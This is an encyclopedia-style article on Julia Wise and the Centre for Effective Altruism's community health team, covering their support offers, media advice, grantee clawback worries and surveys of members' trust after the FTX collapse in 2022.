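# Julia Wise and community support in effective altruism after the FTX collapse

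## Julia Wise, the community health team and the fall of FTX

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and carry out the ways of helping others that do the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs its conferences and its discussion site, the EA Forum. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest funders that year. Julia Wise, a former social worker, worked at CEA, where her job included hearing from members in difficulty. She published two short Forum posts within about a week, one offering support and one on press attention. In 2023 she helped lead a project on reforms at EA organisations.

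The support Julia Wise could offer depended on her job and on her team's place within an organisation that had received FTX money.

### A contact person at CEA

Wise became involved in the movement around 2010 and joined CEA in 2015. She and Catherine Low, a former teacher, served as contact people, whom anyone in the movement can approach with a problem or concern. Wise and Low (2018) wrote in *Contact people for the EA community* that Wise had worked with patients in a psychiatric hospital and inmates in a jail, and had counselled callers to a hotline on domestic violence and sexual assault. She described social work as reducing future harm and connecting people with support, rather than blaming or punishing them, and said she took the same approach in EA.

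She was also a familiar writer on the Forum, where her posts date back to 2013. That year she summarised the arguments for giving now versus giving later. She wrote *Burnout and self-care* in 2015 and a post on making EA groups more welcoming in 2016. *You have more than one goal, and that's fine* (2019) received 292 karma, the Forum's net vote score and a rough sign of approval and attention. From 2017 to 2020 she was president of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity.

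Nicole Ross, not Wise, ran the community health team in November 2022. The team is the group at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) that handles personal problems, complaints and risks in the movement. Wise now describes herself on her Forum profile as head of the team, and CEA's *Julia Wise* page lists her as Community Health Lead. The change came after 12 September 2024, when Low was still referring a reader to Ross as team lead. In 2022 Wise was therefore speaking as a well-known staff member, and Ross and others on the team spoke for themselves.

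CEA belonged to Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of charities, one British and one American, that legally housed it and other projects. In February 2021, Wise still described several of those projects, including the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, as legally part of CEA. Members might approach Wise about misconduct or a lost grant, but she worked for an institution at the centre of the movement, and her managers had their own interests in how a crisis turned out.

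### What the team could and could not do

In spring 2022 the team was starting to look for "thin spots", neglected areas in the movement, and either fill them or find somebody who would. A staff guide, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *For Group Organisers*, compares this to a safety net. The team still handled individual cases, which took up roughly a tenth of its capacity. The Centre's *Updates from Community Health for Q4 2021 & Q1 2022* counts 101 of them between September and April. Twenty-five concerned the media, 18 were problems between people, 11 were personal or mental health problems, and the rest ranged from conflicts of interest to quarrels online. Many members knew the team for its help with private trouble, but the media was already the largest category of cases it named some months before FTX fell. Ross and Wise were also spending much of their time on how the public saw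 EA.

In August 2022, *The community health team's work on interpersonal harm in the community* (Wise, 2022) gave the fullest account of the private side of this work. Wise wrote that when someone reported harassment, cruelty or dishonesty, she could talk to the person responsible, keep them out of CEA's events, inform other groups or organisations, take no action or, very rarely, warn the public. An appendix gives anonymised versions of the 19 cases she counted over a year. In one, written correspondence appeared to confirm that a person had deliberately endangered another member, and Wise barred that person from CEA's conferences. In three others she took no action because, after hearing more, she did not find the behaviour abusive or did not think it called for a response.

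Her hardest problem was confidentiality. Wise gives the composite example of a man she calls Steve. Several people have complained about him, but none will let her tell him so. When he applies to a conference, she turns him down and cannot say why. She concedes that this is unfair to Steve if the complaints are false. She accepts this because people who regret confiding in her will stop doing so, and then nobody will see the pattern when three people have trouble with the same person. She would keep a confidence even when a report alarmed her and she wanted to act, though the main exception was physical danger.

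The argument seems right for harassment, where evidence arrives in small pieces from frightened people. It also depends entirely on members trusting one office, and in November 2021 Wise disclosed two breaches of confidentiality in about 135 cases over six years. In one, she had forwarded a draft critique of a colleague's book to that colleague, forgetting that the critique's author had asked her to keep it private.

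Funders consulted the team about people and projects, which was a further complication for anyone whose livelihood depended on grants. Funders appear in three of the cases in the appendix. In one, a grantmaker had heard a vague rumour of misconduct, and Wise helped the applicant by tracing it to something more minor than it had sounded. But because funders sometimes asked for her opinion, a grantee would have had reason to settle what she could pass on before telling her about a breakdown or a conflict.

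The team did not offer therapy either. The Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA) more recent *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms this, and adds that the team is not CEA's human resources department and does not decide who attends conferences, though it often gives input. *Contact people for the EA community* (Wise, Low and Darnell, 2024) notes that Wise does not act as a social worker in her EA role. The team talked with people who needed care and referred them elsewhere. CEA could sometimes help groups and organisations with a difficult case pay for a mediator or a lawyer.

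### Earlier writing for hard times

Wise had written mostly practical posts for people in distress well before 2022. In *A mental health resource for EA community*, Wise (2017) wrote about mania and psychosis because so much already existed on depression and anxiety. Mania is a period of abnormally high energy and mood that can end in reckless behaviour, and psychosis is a loss of touch with reality. She thought the movement was vulnerable because many of its members were at the age when a first episode is most likely, and many travelled to places where they had few people to rely on.

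She used American prevalence figures to estimate that about 4% of adults would meet the criteria for bipolar disorder or schizophrenia in a given year. She noted that people with psychosis usually wait more than a year for treatment, and that when a mental health charity asked patients who had helped them early on, the most common answer was "no one". Much of the post is therefore written for friends. It covers the early signs, common triggers (including lost sleep for both conditions), what patients had found helpful, and emergency numbers in the United States and Britain. She urged readers to seek medical care and added safety advice for those who would not seek it.

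In March 2020, as the pandemic sent people home, Wise wrote about the strain of self-isolation, which nearly everyone shared. She began by saying that it was a small hardship compared with illness and bereavement. She admitted that she had done very little work the week before and told readers not to expect normal weeks. She advised them to put sleep, food, exercise and company first. She also passed on a doctor's advice to limit how often they checked the news, on the grounds that constant checking causes a lot of anxiety and turns up very little that anyone can act on. She reminded readers that the problems they had been working on, and the need for donations, would still be there after the pandemic.

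Her January 2022 post went further and addressed people whom the movement itself was making miserable. She advised them to think seriously about leaving, perhaps starting with a short break from EA work and reading. Effective altruists often defend rest by arguing that it makes people more useful in the long run. Wise said she would like to tell readers this but did not know whether it was true. She guessed that people who felt they were drowning needed to change something and would eventually do better work, inside or outside EA.

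One reader objected that "okay" was unclear here, since Wise could be promising that nobody would resent a person who left or claiming that the world would be no worse off. Wise agreed that parts of the post were muddled and added narrower statements. She said that she personally would not dislike anyone for leaving, that they had her permission if they wanted somebody's, and that she expected the community to be healthier if people having a terrible time moved away from it. Another commenter still worried that the post offered a kind social norm in place of an ethical argument. The objection has some merit, but the revised post no longer depends on the larger claim. Wise also warned readers that her judgement was probably biased because she wanted the people she knew to be all right.

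### The BitMEX notice

Wise had also told the Forum about an earlier crypto donor in legal trouble. On 1 October 2020 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an American financial regulator, brought a civil case against the owners of BitMEX, a cryptocurrency trading platform. The CFTC (2020) accused them of running an unregistered platform and failing to implement required checks against money laundering. The Department of Justice also filed charges. Ben Delo, a BitMEX cofounder, was a major donor to EA causes.

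The next day, Wise (2020) reported the charges in two short paragraphs in *Charges against BitMEX and cofounders*. She named Delo, described his connection to the movement, said that CEA and two other organisations had learned of the charges when the press reported them, and noted that there were no findings yet. She offered no opinion of him. Delo pleaded guilty in 2022 to violating the Bank Secrecy Act and agreed to pay a $10 million fine.

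In February 2021, Wise posted an update from CEA's operations staff. CEA and its lawyers were writing a policy for checking all its donors. An outside firm now researched anyone giving more than $20,000 a year, and TRM Labs traced the origin of cryptocurrency donations. Some readers thought this excessive. Cullen O'Keefe, who sat on the board of a charity that Delo had funded, argued that turning away money over a donor's wrongdoing would mean fewer lives saved, and that anonymous giving would deal with most of the risks. He later wrote that a conversation he could not disclose had persuaded him that CEA was right. Another reader, Larks, asked whether the new checks would have stopped CEA from accepting Delo's donations. Wise said she was asking the operations staff.

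She defended the policy by appealing more to norms than to law. Many potential donors were making money in crypto and other new fields where society had not settled the rules, she wrote, and some ways of earning could damage EA by spreading the idea that it hardly matters how people get their money so long as they give it away. Critics made a similar charge against the movement over Bankman-Fried 21 months later. The policy's checks could establish who a donor was and where the coins had come from, but they did not cover the accounts of the donor's company, so they probably would not have revealed what FTX was doing with its customers' deposits.

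### The collapse of FTX

In early November 2022, doubts about the finances of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, led customers to rush to withdraw their money from FTX. The exchange could not pay them and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. About $8 billion of customers' money was missing, much of it because FTX had let Alameda use their deposits. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

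Sam Bankman-Fried had much closer ties to effective altruism than an ordinary donor. In *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, Kahn (2022) reported for Fortune that Bankman-Fried often told journalists he had gone into finance only because of "earning to give", the EA idea of taking a well-paid job in order to donate more. He had pledged to give away his whole fortune, once estimated at more than $22 billion. He gave partly through the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of his FTX Foundation. At its launch in February 2022, the fund was aiming for first-year grants of $100 million or more, with $1 billion as the upper limit. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million.

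Part of that went to the movement's own institutions. Kahn lists $13.9 million for CEA and $15 million for Longview, whose listed advisers included Nick Beckstead, the fund's chief executive, and Will MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism and also advised the fund. For comparison, CEA's British charity had reported total assets of £23 million in June 2021. The charity had listed the loss of major donors and serious damage to its reputation in its filings as risks to plan for, and both happened when FTX collapsed.

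Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and another large donor to EA causes, wrote that the movement had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's conduct or given him a convenient excuse for it. MacAskill replied to such criticism that anyone who had committed fraud had abandoned the movement's principles, and he cited earlier writing in which he and others had warned against doing harm for the sake of a greater good. He left open the possibility that the movement had contributed to Bankman-Fried's standing, writing, "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed."

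The people who lost the most had no connection with the movement. Customers could not withdraw their savings, investors lost their stakes, and FTX's staff lost their jobs and in some cases money they had kept on the exchange. The damage inside the movement was different, because a grant is often a promise of future payments. ProPublica, the investigative newsroom, had received the first part of a $5 million grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation when it learned that the payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold. It told its staff that it would find the money elsewhere. Our World in Data, a research site, avoided this because its trustees had made their own checks and turned down a $7.5 million offer from the Future Fund.

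A researcher living on a grant, or someone who had left a job counting on one, had no such reserves or trustees. The Future Fund's team, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned that week. They wrote of "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" that had paid for their work, and said the fund probably could not honour many of the grants it had committed. They gave grantees an email address and promised to answer what they could in a personal capacity.

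## Offers of support and advice about the press, November 2022

### An offer to talk

Wise published *Community support given FTX situation* on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. She referred only to the company's "financial troubles". She had in mind people with investments on the exchange, people whose projects the FTX Foundation was funding, and people worried about what the change would mean for the world. She wrote, "I know people want answers, and I wish CEA had information to share."

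She could offer people someone to talk to. The team had already heard from people who felt worried, angry or sad, and anyone else who wanted to "chat or vent" could fill in a contact form. She admitted that a form was not very warm and promised that a real person would reply soon. According to an addition to the post, other CEA staff were now helping to answer, so the team probably had more messages than it could handle alone, though Wise gave no numbers. She did not mention that CEA had itself taken FTX money, which a grantee might have wanted to know before confiding in its staff.

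The post received 265 karma and 52 comments. Wise later added links to an international list of crisis helplines, the Effective Peer Support Network, and a post she said she liked, *For the mental health of those affected by the FTX crisis*, by a Forum member named Damon.

Two mental health projects in the movement, Rethink Wellbeing and the Mental Health Navigator, had set up the network within days. *Effective Peer Support Network in FTX crisis (Update)*, posted on 14 November by Emily, one of the organisers, explains how it worked. A public table listed people with experience of supporting others, and anyone could contact them free of charge. Volunteers added themselves if they could spare at least an hour over the next few weeks. The table included the community health team, as well as coaches and therapists who knew the movement. The network also had an online chat workspace on Slack,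 where members could form small closed groups around a shared problem such as loss or fear about the future. People could talk to a trained helper anonymously if they signed up with a nickname and an email address that did not contain their name. The organisers warned that the workspace was not an emergency service.

It is hard to tell how many people used any of this. Emily wrote that more people were joining but did not say how many. She did report about 300 sign-ups for Effective Peer Support, but that was Rethink Wellbeing's planned programme of organised groups, and most of those people had signed up after a post in October, before the crisis. Rethink Wellbeing, one of the main sources of help for stranded grantees, had expected FTX to fund that programme. It was now looking for $25,000 to $32,500 to run a simple first version for people hurt by the collapse.

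Other volunteers also offered help. In *Get free emotional support during the FTX crisis*, one said they were not a qualified therapist and had learned several methods by trying them on themselves. Such help may be useful to someone who is lonely or frightened, but it would be a poor substitute for treatment, and the volunteer directed people in crisis elsewhere.

The Forum's list of *FTX-collapse-related resources* also includes emergency funding from a group called Nonlinear and an invitation from Open Philanthropy, the large funder backed by Dustin Moskovitz, for affected grantees to apply for money. Open Philanthropy's invitation received 415 karma, compared with 265 for Wise's post and 134 for the peer network. This order fits what readers were asking for in the comments on Wise's post, though votes are a crude measure and people may upvote a funding notice just to keep it visible.

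### What readers wanted to know

Several commenters simply thanked the team. One called its work "evergreen, but especially pertinent this week".

Others wanted information about grants from the Future Fund, which had recently approved a large round that it had not yet paid. At least one recipient had heard that payments were on hold. One commenter suggested that the best "community support intervention" would be to find out what was happening and say so clearly, and added that many people had believed that money "committed" to the fund was already in a separate legal entity. Another reader thought it would be "egregious" if promised grants failed because the money had not been set aside in this way. A third, a lawyer, replied that no competent adviser would let the foundation keep paying while its money might be the proceeds of fraud, so the pause revealed very little.

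Some readers worried more about the movement's image. Arghya, who had trusted Bankman-Fried and still hoped FTX would recover, urged the team to prepare strong answers for university organisers and staff facing difficult questions. A reader who asked for an official position that local groups could use was told there was none, though CEA's groups team had written a document with some information and guidance.

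A question about whether anyone was reconsidering their place in the movement got few replies. One person said EA's governance had already troubled them and now troubled them somewhat more, but that the many discussions under way made them more optimistic about change. Another claimed that the movement tolerated disagreement only within its own principles, and found it "extremely troubling" that nobody seemed to have left over FTX. It was the first week, and someone who had decided to leave might well not have announced it under a post offering support.

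One reader asked whether it was right to keep spending the money if it came from fraud, rather than return it to the victims. A recipient of a small grant said they could probably afford to give it back, but wanted to know whether it would go to someone in need or someone rich. The Future Fund had also paid for a programme they were on, which cost much more, and they could not easily repay their share. Others thought that money already spent in good faith was gone and that nobody should empty their savings to replace it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, made a similar argument in a separate post on 12 November about grantees who had already done the work they were paid for.

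Returning money could be complicated even for grantees who wanted to do it. A commenter on *Process for Returning FTX Funds Announced* pointed out that an American who counted a grant as self-employment income in 2022 and repaid it in a later year might owe payroll taxes on the income and get no matching relief for the repayment. *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks* urged grantees to help the bankrupt estate recover its money, and someone responded in capital letters that readers should never follow such advice from people who were not lawyers.

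### The law on clawbacks

By then much of the thread under Wise's post had turned to bankruptcy law. Commenters were trying to work out the risk of a clawback, in which a bankrupt company's estate recovers money the company paid out before it failed. Grantees needed some idea of that risk to decide whether to spend, save or return their grants.

One commenter, Tyrone-Jay Barugh, had received a grant in March 2022. American law gave the estate two main routes to such a payment:

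| Rule | How far back it reaches from 11 November 2022 | A grant paid in March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 90 days, to mid-August 2022 | Outside |
| Fraudulent transfer | Two years, to November 2020 | Inside |

The preference rule is meant to stop a failing debtor from favouring some creditors over others. One commenter gave the example that a man who owes $100,000 to a friend and $100,000 to a bank cannot pay off the friend and then file for bankruptcy. Barugh's grant came months too early for the rule to apply. He wrote that he was not especially worried, though he might have held off spending a more recent grant.

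The fraudulent transfer rule was less comforting because, despite its name, it does not require the estate to show that anyone meant to cheat. The estate need only show that the debtor received less than "reasonably equivalent value" for its money and was in a weak financial condition when it paid, such as being insolvent or having too little capital for its business. A grant almost always fails the test of equivalent value, because the donor gets little or nothing in return. A claim against Barugh would therefore have depended largely on the state of FTX's finances in March 2022, which he had no way of knowing.

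He might still have had a defence, because the rule exempts many charitable donations, but commenters were unsure whether the exemption covered grants to individuals. They also disagreed about whether American, Bahamian or Antiguan law would apply, and one noted that some American states allow claims going back six years. Another recalled that much of the compensation for victims of Bernard Madoff's investment fraud came from earlier investors who had known nothing about it.

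Molly Kovite, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, wrote in the thread that her organisation would publish an explainer. She missed her deadline over a holiday weekend and posted *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* on 13 November. She wrote that anyone who had received money from the bankrupt FTX companies since about 11 August should expect a request to return some or all of it, though it was too early to say for any particular grant. She stressed that she could not advise grantees individually. The post received 367 karma. This explainer from another organisation's lawyer was probably the most useful thing anyone could have given worried grantees that week.

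For most small grantees the threat faded over two years. Effective Ventures, CEA's legal parent, was the first of the movement's central institutions to settle. According to *EV updates*, its two charities had paid the estate $26,786,503 by December 2023, equal to everything they received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. According to an examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, whose findings Kovite highlighted in *FTX Examiner Report* (2024), the estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 donations and had pursued the largest first. They had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without going to court, and had concluded that the smallest donations would cost more to recover than they would bring in. By comparison, *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow's Mite* puts FTX's explicitly philanthropic giving at $190 million.

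Kovite could not tell what the cut-off was for the "smallest" donations. She knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received letters demanding repayment. The estate also took at least one larger grantee, Lightcone Infrastructure, to court. Lightcone, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, had offered a settlement that the estate rejected. The payments at issue began on 3 March 2022, well outside the shorter, 90-day window that commenters had warned Barugh not to rely on.

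The estate's two-year deadline for filing such claims passed in November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* told grantees that they should now be safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed an agreement extending the deadline. Barugh replied that the limit in New Zealand was six years, but he doubted that an American law firm would hire lawyers there over such a small sum. By then, another recipient had given their whole grant to GiveWell's top charities fund and GiveDirectly, which both help people in poverty. They considered the moral question settled, though none of the money went to FTX's customers.

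The estate continued to dispute other money meant for charity. In January 2026 a judge allowed Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former FTX employee, to direct $650,000 of his bonus to the non-profit 1Day Sooner (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-FTX Employee Can Give Bonus to Effective Altruism Group*, 2026). The estate's trust said it would appeal (Lever, *FTX Trust To Appeal Loss On Ch. 11 Charity Claim Dispute*, 2026).

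### Advice about journalists

The risk of lawsuits also affected what people could safely tell reporters. Wise had been preparing members for press attention since May 2022, when she wrote *EA will likely get more attention soon* on behalf of staff at CEA, Open Philanthropy and the Forethought Foundation. She expected this attention because the movement was giving away more money and MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* was about to appear. For several years most EA organisations had barely sought coverage, and CEA had mostly advised caution with journalists. Wise defended that caution but said it had led the movement to miss chances to explain itself. She was asking projects for success stories to offer to reporters, and several organisations were working with a communications firm.

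She still advised restraint towards critics. She said organisations would explain their own views rather than repeat and rebut misconceptions, and that members who disagreed with a hostile article might do best to ignore it. A journalist in the comments approved of CEA's guide to dealing with the press but made a point that looks better in hindsight: reporters have a civic duty to write about concentrations of money and power, and the movement should not expect to avoid coverage by declining to engage.

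That summer CEA hired Shakeel Hashim as head of communications. He started in September, about two months before FTX failed. In a comment on *EA in the mainstream media*, CEA admitted that it had been a mistake not to do more communications work sooner.

Wise returned to the subject on 17 November in *Media attention on EA (again)*, which received 170 karma. She wrote that EA was certainly getting more attention, "and not for the reason I expected". She said CEA's usual advice still applied. She had misspoken to journalists more than once, and she thought interviews were especially difficult now because any public comment about FTX could have legal consequences. Members could ask Hashim for advice. She expected a run of negative articles and thought a typical member could do little about them. She thanked people whose projects could continue, and added that doomscrolling was "not that good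 for most of us".

Wise wrote that the leaders of EA organisations could not say much, and acknowledged that this was frustrating. She said that none of her advice meant "stop discussing community problems and how to solve them", and she called it important work to reckon with what had happened and what the movement should change.

Most of the replies discussed the practical advice. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, told members to settle in advance whether an interview was on the record, ask for approval of their quotations and make their own recording. He advised anyone unwilling to take these steps to refuse the interview. Lin BL pointed out that the Forum was public, and Hashim confirmed that journalists could and often would quote it. Forbes had already done so. A person in distress who wrote frankly on the Forum about losing a grant could therefore end up in a news story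 without speaking to a reporter, which made the private form in Wise's earlier post more valuable.

### Silence and who speaks for the movement

Milan Griffes objected to the description of leaders as unable to say much, writing that they were "deciding not to say a lot". Michael_PJ called this a snarky way of disagreeing without giving an argument. Greg Colbourn then offered an argument by quoting Oliver Habryka, who ran Lightcone. Habryka had written that this was a crucial time to be open, and that guardedness and "dumb PR games" were among the main reasons the movement was in trouble.

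Griffes was right about Wise's verb. Speaking against legal advice is risky, but someone still has to weigh that risk against the harm of staying silent, and her wording hid that decision. The risk was real, though, because Effective Ventures was exposed to a claim of nearly $27 million, and a careless statement by one of its leaders might have helped the other side.

Wise had described Hashim as working on communications for all of EA rather than for CEA. An anonymous commenter asked what would ensure this if the interests of EA and CEA diverged, and gave the example of allegations that several CEA board members had known since 2018 about unethical behaviour by Bankman-Fried at Alameda. The comment received 49 karma and no direct reply. The question was fair, since a press officer employed by CEA would have found it very hard to push CEA's own board for an answer.

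Chana Messinger, another CEA employee, wrote about the pressure to conform two days later, in a personal capacity. In *Trying to keep my head on straight* (2022), she said that there was "no party line" and that members had no duty to protect EA as a brand. They could question the judgement and integrity of its leaders, and they could also say something that looked bad seemed acceptable to them. Much of her advice was about thinking clearly while upset. She suggested deciding in advance how one's views would change if FTX's customers got all their money back, or if its conduct turned out to be unethical but legal. She was trying to act only on decisions that she had agreed with for 48 hours straight.

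Messinger also reminded readers that reporters were reading the Forum, and invited anyone who felt pushed towards an official view to tell the community health team. Miller, replying to her, thought that the urge to defend one's group was natural and no cause for guilt. He also warned that if people were seen as traitors in a crisis, their reputations might suffer later, a risk that Messinger, a CEA employee, could not remove by saying there was no party line.

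The argument widened in December, when a member writing as Arepo published *Revisiting EA's media policy* (2022), which received 239 karma. Arepo criticized CEA's "fidelity model", set out in 2017, according to which the movement's ideas were too nuanced for most reporting and a bad account of them could be worse than none. He argued that CEA had never tested this. If supporters stay silent, he wrote, journalists will rely on detractors, and promoting only a few approved spokespeople leaves the whole movement vulnerable when one of them is disgraced. Bankman-Fried had been among the few encouraged to speak. Arepo wanted CEA to experiment, perhaps by relaxing its advice first in languages with few speakers, where mistakes would do less harm. He added that Hashim had read a draft and seemed to agree with much of it.

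Habryka, who had called for openness in November, defended the caution about interviews. He said that almost everyone he knew who had given one about the community in the past decade regretted it, because the journalist had twisted their words. He preferred that people publish their own views in writing. Sebastian Schwiecker, who founded the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden, had a better experience. He had spoken to 20 or 30 journalists in three years, turned none away, and considered every resulting piece good for the cause on balance. He acknowledged that he mostly discussed giving to present-day causes, which is easier to explain, and in countries where few people had heard of EA.

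Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thought that Arepo exaggerated CEA's control and that CEA had become much keener on press coverage from 2020 onward. He suspected that the publicity for MacAskill's book had made matters worse, because it left EA fresh in reporters' minds when FTX collapsed. Arepo replied that years of steady and varied coverage would have made it harder for the public to identify the movement with one philosopher and one donor.

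Both sides relied mostly on anecdotes, and one of Arepo's proved weak. He partly blamed CEA's guidance for a mocking article in The Economist about a hotel for effective altruists in Blackpool, whose residents had turned the reporter away. He amended his post after Holly Morgan, who had dealt with the reporter, replied that she had acted mostly on her own experience and was exhausted from running retreats there. John Maxwell suggested, half-jokingly, that members flip a coin for each interview request and compare the resulting articles.

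Messinger agreed with a commenter that members had no obligation to follow CEA's media policy, though she thought talking to a journalist without any guidance could be a mistake. Wise's November post had not claimed that members had to follow CEA's advice either. Many readers nevertheless took the advice as a rule, and Arepo had heard of an organisation, which he did not name, that lost funding partly because a funder thought it too accommodating to the press. A grantee who had just lost FTX's money and heard the same story would have had good reason not to talk to journalists.

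## Trust in the movement and in the team after the collapse

### The December 2022 survey

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, was already running its 2022 survey of effective altruists when FTX failed. In December it worked with CEA to add questions about the crisis. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) analysed 1,312 responses, 1,012 from the main survey and 300 from a separate form. CEA therefore helped with a survey that measured trust in CEA, although the results were not favourable to it.

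Respondents rated their satisfaction with the EA community from 1 to 10 and tried to recall how satisfied they had been at the start of November. The current rating was on average 0.54 points lower than the recalled one, and the median fell from 8 to 7.

Most of the new doubts were about institutions and people. Some 58% said the crisis had given them concerns about the organisations that fund and support the movement, such as CEA, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, while 55% had new concerns about the community and its norms, and 48% about the leaders of those organisations. Only 25% had new concerns about EA's principles. An anonymous donor drew the same distinction that month in *I'm less approving of the EA community now* (2022). The donor trusted CEA less and suspected, without proof, that EA organisations were using legal advice as an excuse for silence, but still supported the principles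 and meant to keep giving.

Large majorities of respondents still tended to trust each of the three organisations in the survey. Open Philanthropy scored highest, then 80,000 Hours, then CEA. But 31% of respondents had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leadership, and 38% were less likely to associate themselves with EA in public. Highly engaged members seemed to trust CEA less than moderately engaged ones did. They were also the most likely to have dealt with CEA directly, so it is hard to attribute their lower trust to bad press.

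Another 13% said the crisis had substantially harmed their mental health in the short term, and 4% expected lasting harm. Sleegers and Moss called these percentages very small, but 13% of 1,312 people is about 170, well above the 101 cases the community health team counted before the crisis.

More respondents thought the community had responded well so far (47%) than thought it had not (21%), but they were divided over whether it should look very different (39% wanted this and 42% did not). People who prioritized global poverty and mental health had more concerns than those who prioritized AI and other threats to humanity's long-term future. Less engaged members wanted more change. One reader worried that without reform the movement would become narrower and more "hardcore", but another pointed out that the gap between more and less engaged members was modest, about 4.2 against 3.7 on a seven-point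 scale.

### How large was the fall?

Sleegers and Moss described the drop in satisfaction as "significant, but small". A summary of several surveys in mid-2023, *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA*, concluded that the crash had not changed feelings towards EA much overall. One reader replied that half a point was "a big drop". The reader argued that people who would rate a community 3 out of 10 have usually left it, so scores of this kind mostly run from about 7 to 9.5.

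A commenter with access to the data then looked at the 951 people who had given both ratings. Satisfaction had fallen for 43% of them, stayed the same for 53% and risen for 4%. Of those whose rating fell, 67% dropped one point, 22% dropped two, and the rest dropped three to five.

The commenter used these figures to calculate a "probability of superiority", roughly the share of people who would say they had been happier before the crisis if they had to choose. Adding everyone whose rating fell (42.7%) to half of those whose rating did not change (another 26.6% of respondents) gives 69.3%, where 50% would mean no overall change. This is equivalent to a drop of about 0.7 standard deviations, a medium effect by the usual convention, though the commenter advised readers to think about what losing a point would mean to them instead of relying on that label.

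The critics had the stronger argument. "Small" fairly describes the average change, but it obscures that more than four in ten of these respondents became less satisfied that month.

A harder problem is that respondents chose to take part. Angry members may have been especially keen to answer, or they may already have left. Of the people who reached the optional FTX questions, 80.1% agreed to answer them, close to the 83.1% who had agreed to other optional questions before the crisis. The topic therefore put few people off, but the comparison leaves out anyone who never opened the survey. The sample is better for comparisons among respondents, such as which organisation they trusted least, than for estimating how many effective altruists lost faith.

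The survey also cannot prove that FTX caused the fall. Satisfaction declined at every level of engagement after the news broke, but different kinds of people may have answered in different weeks. Sleegers accepted this in the comments but still thought the conclusion was fair, and that seems right, since respondents also reported concerns and a loss of trust specifically because of FTX.

### A year later

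*Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports the answers to some of the same questions, asked again between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024. There were 398 responses, mostly from people who had taken an earlier survey and agreed to hear about others. Satisfaction had fallen a little further. The table shows these figures beside the 2020 and 2022 averages from *EA Survey 2022* and the 2024 average.

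| When people answered | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.26 |
| 2022, all answers | 7.16 |
| 2022, after the collapse only | 6.99 |
| December 2023 to January 2024 | 6.77 |
| 2024 | 7.11 |

The 2024 average was not significantly below the 2020 average, so the people who remained seem to have largely recovered. Part of the rebound may be due to differences between the surveys, since the low figure before 2024 came from a much smaller survey with narrower recruitment.

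Moss and his colleagues also found that people's recall of their past satisfaction was unreliable. People matched across both surveys had rated their satisfaction at 7.4 just after the collapse, but a year later they remembered it as 6.9. That error is about as large as the original 0.54-point fall, which also relied on recall, though over weeks rather than a year. The researchers suggested that people might have been remembering a later low point, after more details of the scandal had come out.

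One commenter added the two falls together and got a total of 0.7 to 1.4 points. They also noticed that almost nobody had given the lowest score, and took this as a sign that the unhappiest members had left. The researchers replied that the lowest scores had always been rare, so a sample of 398 was too small to support this conclusion. The commenter's guess is still plausible, since people who leave a movement have little reason to fill in its surveys.

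Changes in behaviour are easier to interpret than a satisfaction score. The follow-up found that 39% of respondents had become less engaged over the past year and 29% more engaged. It also found that 31% had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas, 15% had stopped promoting EA for a time, and only 2.5% had stopped donating. Satisfied members had also dropped the name, and the researchers believed some of them simply thought it unwise to use in public for the time being.

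CEA remained the least trusted of the three organisations, more than 0.8 standard deviations below each of the others, and trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy had slipped since 2022. FTX was no longer the main complaint. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for dissatisfaction, 13% called FTX a very important reason, compared with 22% for the movement's choice of causes and 20% for its leadership. One of the researchers suggested that members had long deferred to the central organisations, but that FTX had weakened this habit and made them more receptive to older criticisms.

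Nearly half of respondents (46%) wanted more change in response to FTX than they had seen, and 41% agreed that EA had a "vacuum of leadership". A researcher put little weight on the leadership result because the question was somewhat leading.

### The community health team in 2023

The community health team belonged to the least trusted of these organisations. In November 2022 its head, Nicole Ross, stepped back to concentrate on her work on EV's American board, which was dealing with the FTX crisis, and Chana Messinger became interim head. Members with a complaint about EV's leadership would have been taking it to a team whose permanent head helped govern EV.

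On 26 January 2023, Catherine Low offered to listen to people's worries about the movement, however vague, in *Have worries about EA? Want to chat?*, which received 164 karma. She wrote that she was disappointed, frustrated and a bit angry about things she had read on the Forum, but could not tell whether this was an important signal or the result of too much time online. She advised people to remember that no single EA space was the whole movement, to try a different one, and sometimes to step back for a while. People could contact her by email or through a form that allowed anonymity, and she could sometimes make time for a video call.

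An anonymous complaint in the comments, later withdrawn, led to a discussion of where people could take complaints about the team itself. Messinger offered to hear them. A reader said that someone who had a bad experience with one team member would probably not trust another, and Messinger agreed this was understandable. The reader described a former employer that had paid for an outside counsellor. A similar arrangement would have suited grantees who wanted to talk to somebody with no friends among the movement's funders.

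The team described itself more fully on 10 May in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community Health & Special Projects* (2023). It had taken that name because people mostly associated it with mental health and harm between individuals, though it also advised on matters such as risky projects and work with minors. It hoped the new name would encourage people to report a wider range of concerns. Low now handled most individual cases, and Charlotte Darnell was joining to help. Wise concentrated on projects such as organisational reform.

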